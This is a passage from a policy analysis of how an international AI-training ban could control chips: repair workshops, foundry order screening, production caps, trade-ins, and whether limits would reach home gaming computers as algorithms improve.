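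Repair is a separate weakness, because a skilled workshop can keep hidden chips running for years. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from sale to China, and that one handled up to 500 AI chips a month. A government could license such workshops and require them to check serial numbers against the register. Scher and colleagues would include the repair trade in black-market monitoring, since a technician may be the only outsider who sees a hidden chip.

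Cutting off repairs would also make hidden hardware wear out sooner. By the earlier estimates, careful maintenance could keep a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s above 384 working chips for almost ten years longer. Repair controls could plausibly shorten that extension, but they would barely affect an owner with spare parts and a capable engineer.

These rules would conflict with the "right to repair" movement, which wants people to be free to fix what they own. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) cites the movement in its case against building controls into chips. The objection is much weaker for a $30,000 data-centre chip than for a gaming card or laptop, so a government could reasonably exempt consumer repairs.

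### Controlling new supply

Screening orders at foundries addresses a gap that registers of finished AI chips would miss, because a buyer can have less advanced chips made to its own design. Instead of counting the transistors on each chip, as American rules do, a ban could estimate the computing power of a whole order, using the same rough method as for home-made chips:

- H100-equivalents = number of chips × transistors per chip × clock speed ÷ (80 billion × 1.7 GHz)

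By this measure, an order for 10 million simple control chips with a million transistors each, running at 100 megahertz, comes to about 7 H100-equivalents, while an order for about 25,000 chips like a 2004 GeForce graphics processor would reach 16. The formula therefore separates many harmless orders at old factories from suspicious ones. It doesn't work at modern factories, where every large order of phone processors would exceed the limit. Engineers would have to examine the chip designs there.

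Foundries would have to share confidential information about their customers, and regulators would have to combine records from different foundries to catch a buyer who splits an order. They would also need to check who the buyer is, as the Sophgo case showed.

Drug controls suggest that action against suppliers can work quickly but may not last. In May 1995, American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from around 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions in California dropped by about half. The price returned to normal within four months as producers found other suppliers, and purity and admissions mostly recovered within a year and a half. Anyone cut off from AI chips would have far fewer alternatives, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

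A cap on chip production would slow the growth of the stock that inspectors have to track. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A's version as a cap-and-trade system, in which companies trade a limited number of permits and the proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. A cap would leave existing chips in place and make them more valuable, as the closed registry did for machine guns. Higher prices would deter some buyers but give owners more reason to keep old chips running and smugglers more reason to steal new ones.

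### Replacing old chips with licensed ones

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists the options for chips that lack hardware controls. Governments could order a firmware update, fit extra security parts, replace the chips in major data centres over roughly three to five years, or scrap every old chip. They could also ban the production of uncontrolled chips and wait for controlled ones to replace them. Only scrapping would cover almost all AI hardware, but it is very expensive.

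A trade-in might persuade more small owners than a buyback, because they could keep doing their work. It could also be cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, replacing the capacity of an H100 bought three years ago costs about a third of the original price, or roughly $10,000. Owners of older gaming cards might welcome the exchange for the same reason.

The main obstacle to a trade-in is that nobody sells suitable replacements yet. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that chips with strong protection against tampering could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 if governments and manufacturers made a determined effort. Add-on devices that only reveal tampering could be ready between 2029 and 2033. Until then, a trade-in would replace one uncontrolled chip with another, so governments would do better to buy or store the old ones.

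### Would control spread to home computers?

The controls described so far would affect chip companies, data centres and a few owners. People disagree about whether those controls would be enough for a ban.

The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that a ban could control AI chips without affecting most computer owners. An H100 costs about $40,000, so anyone whose computer cost less can be sure it doesn't contain one. The essay compares Plan A to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never encounter the rules. The essay also reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

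According to the essay, controls on medicines burden doctors and patients with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. Small AI companies and university researchers would face similar problems. The 5–10% estimate also concerns a frontier model, which takes far more computing than the draft treaty allows. About 2,300 RTX 4090s match the combined speed of 384 H100s on paper, but they would be slower in practice.

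Price is also a poor guide to which devices will matter later. If computing kept getting 30% cheaper every year, the capacity of a $40,000 H100 would cost around $1,100 after ten years. Some hobbyists already buy old server hardware because it is much cheaper than equally powerful new equipment, and they would be the first to reach any fixed limit. A ban that stopped the development of better chips would slow the fall in prices, but old data-centre chips would still reach the second-hand market unless the resale rules worked.

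Under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could tax or cap it, or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips to make them useless for training AI. The essay projects that production would reach that level in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom.

Redesigning gaming cards to limit their use for AI would be difficult, because games and AI rely on similar arithmetic. IAPS knows of no technical definition that would separate gaming cards from data-centre chips without being easy for designers to get around. Removing the special AI circuits from an RTX 4090 would only halve its training speed, because its ordinary graphics circuits can do about 83 trillion operations per second, compared with 165 trillion for the AI circuits. Limits on memory or on the links between cards would probably restrict AI use more.

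Software locks have a poor record too. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction on one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it on most of the others.

Other critics think better algorithms would eventually force a ban to cover computers in people's homes. The table shows how far the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall if algorithms kept improving threefold each year.

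| Years from now | Limit in H100-equivalents | Smallest set of gaming cards above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 97 RTX 4090s |
| 2 | 1.8 | 11 RTX 4090s |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 RTX 4090s |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1 mid-range card |

In this calculation, the rule would affect a few enthusiasts after two years and owners of tens of millions of ordinary gaming computers after six. The draft's research ban is meant to spare governments from ever having to monitor home computers. If the ban reduced the factor by which the limit falls each year from three to 1.3, the limit would take about 17 years, instead of about four, to reach the level of a single RTX 4090.

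Opponents reply that a research ban is itself a serious intrusion, and that one person with a good idea could undo years of restraint. Supporters think progress depends mainly on industrial investment, which a government can stop without watching individuals. Both views have some support in the history of AI. Large companies paid for most of the experiments behind recent models, but a team of eight people developed the transformer.

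A third view is that time would solve much of the problem. If a ban delayed dangerous home computing by decades, engineers could design computers in the meantime that keep their owners' data private but block prohibited training. Nobody would have to confiscate existing computers, because people would replace them anyway. Phones and game consoles already run mostly approved software, and few owners complain.

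The comparison with phones leaves out that anyone who dislikes a phone's restrictions can buy an unrestricted computer instead. A universal rule would remove that choice and give enormous power to whoever approves the software. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns that earlier technical locks, particularly in entertainment, made products obsolete and prevented people from preserving protected works. It is also unclear whether a computer could be built to refuse only dangerous training. It would have to distinguish that training from scientific computing or work on an ordinary small AI model without reporting what its owner is doing, and nobody has shown how to do this.

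A simpler device could limit how much AI arithmetic a machine does in total, or how fast it exchanges data with other machines, without inspecting the work. It would do less, but it would be easier to build and would reveal less about the machine's owner.

Any such plan also has to finish before ordinary computers become dangerous. Suppose engineers needed ten years to develop the new computers and owners took another ten to replace their old ones. For the limit to stay above a single RTX 4090 throughout those 20 years, the computing needed for a given level of ability could fall by a factor of at most 1.26 a year (96 to the power of 1/20).
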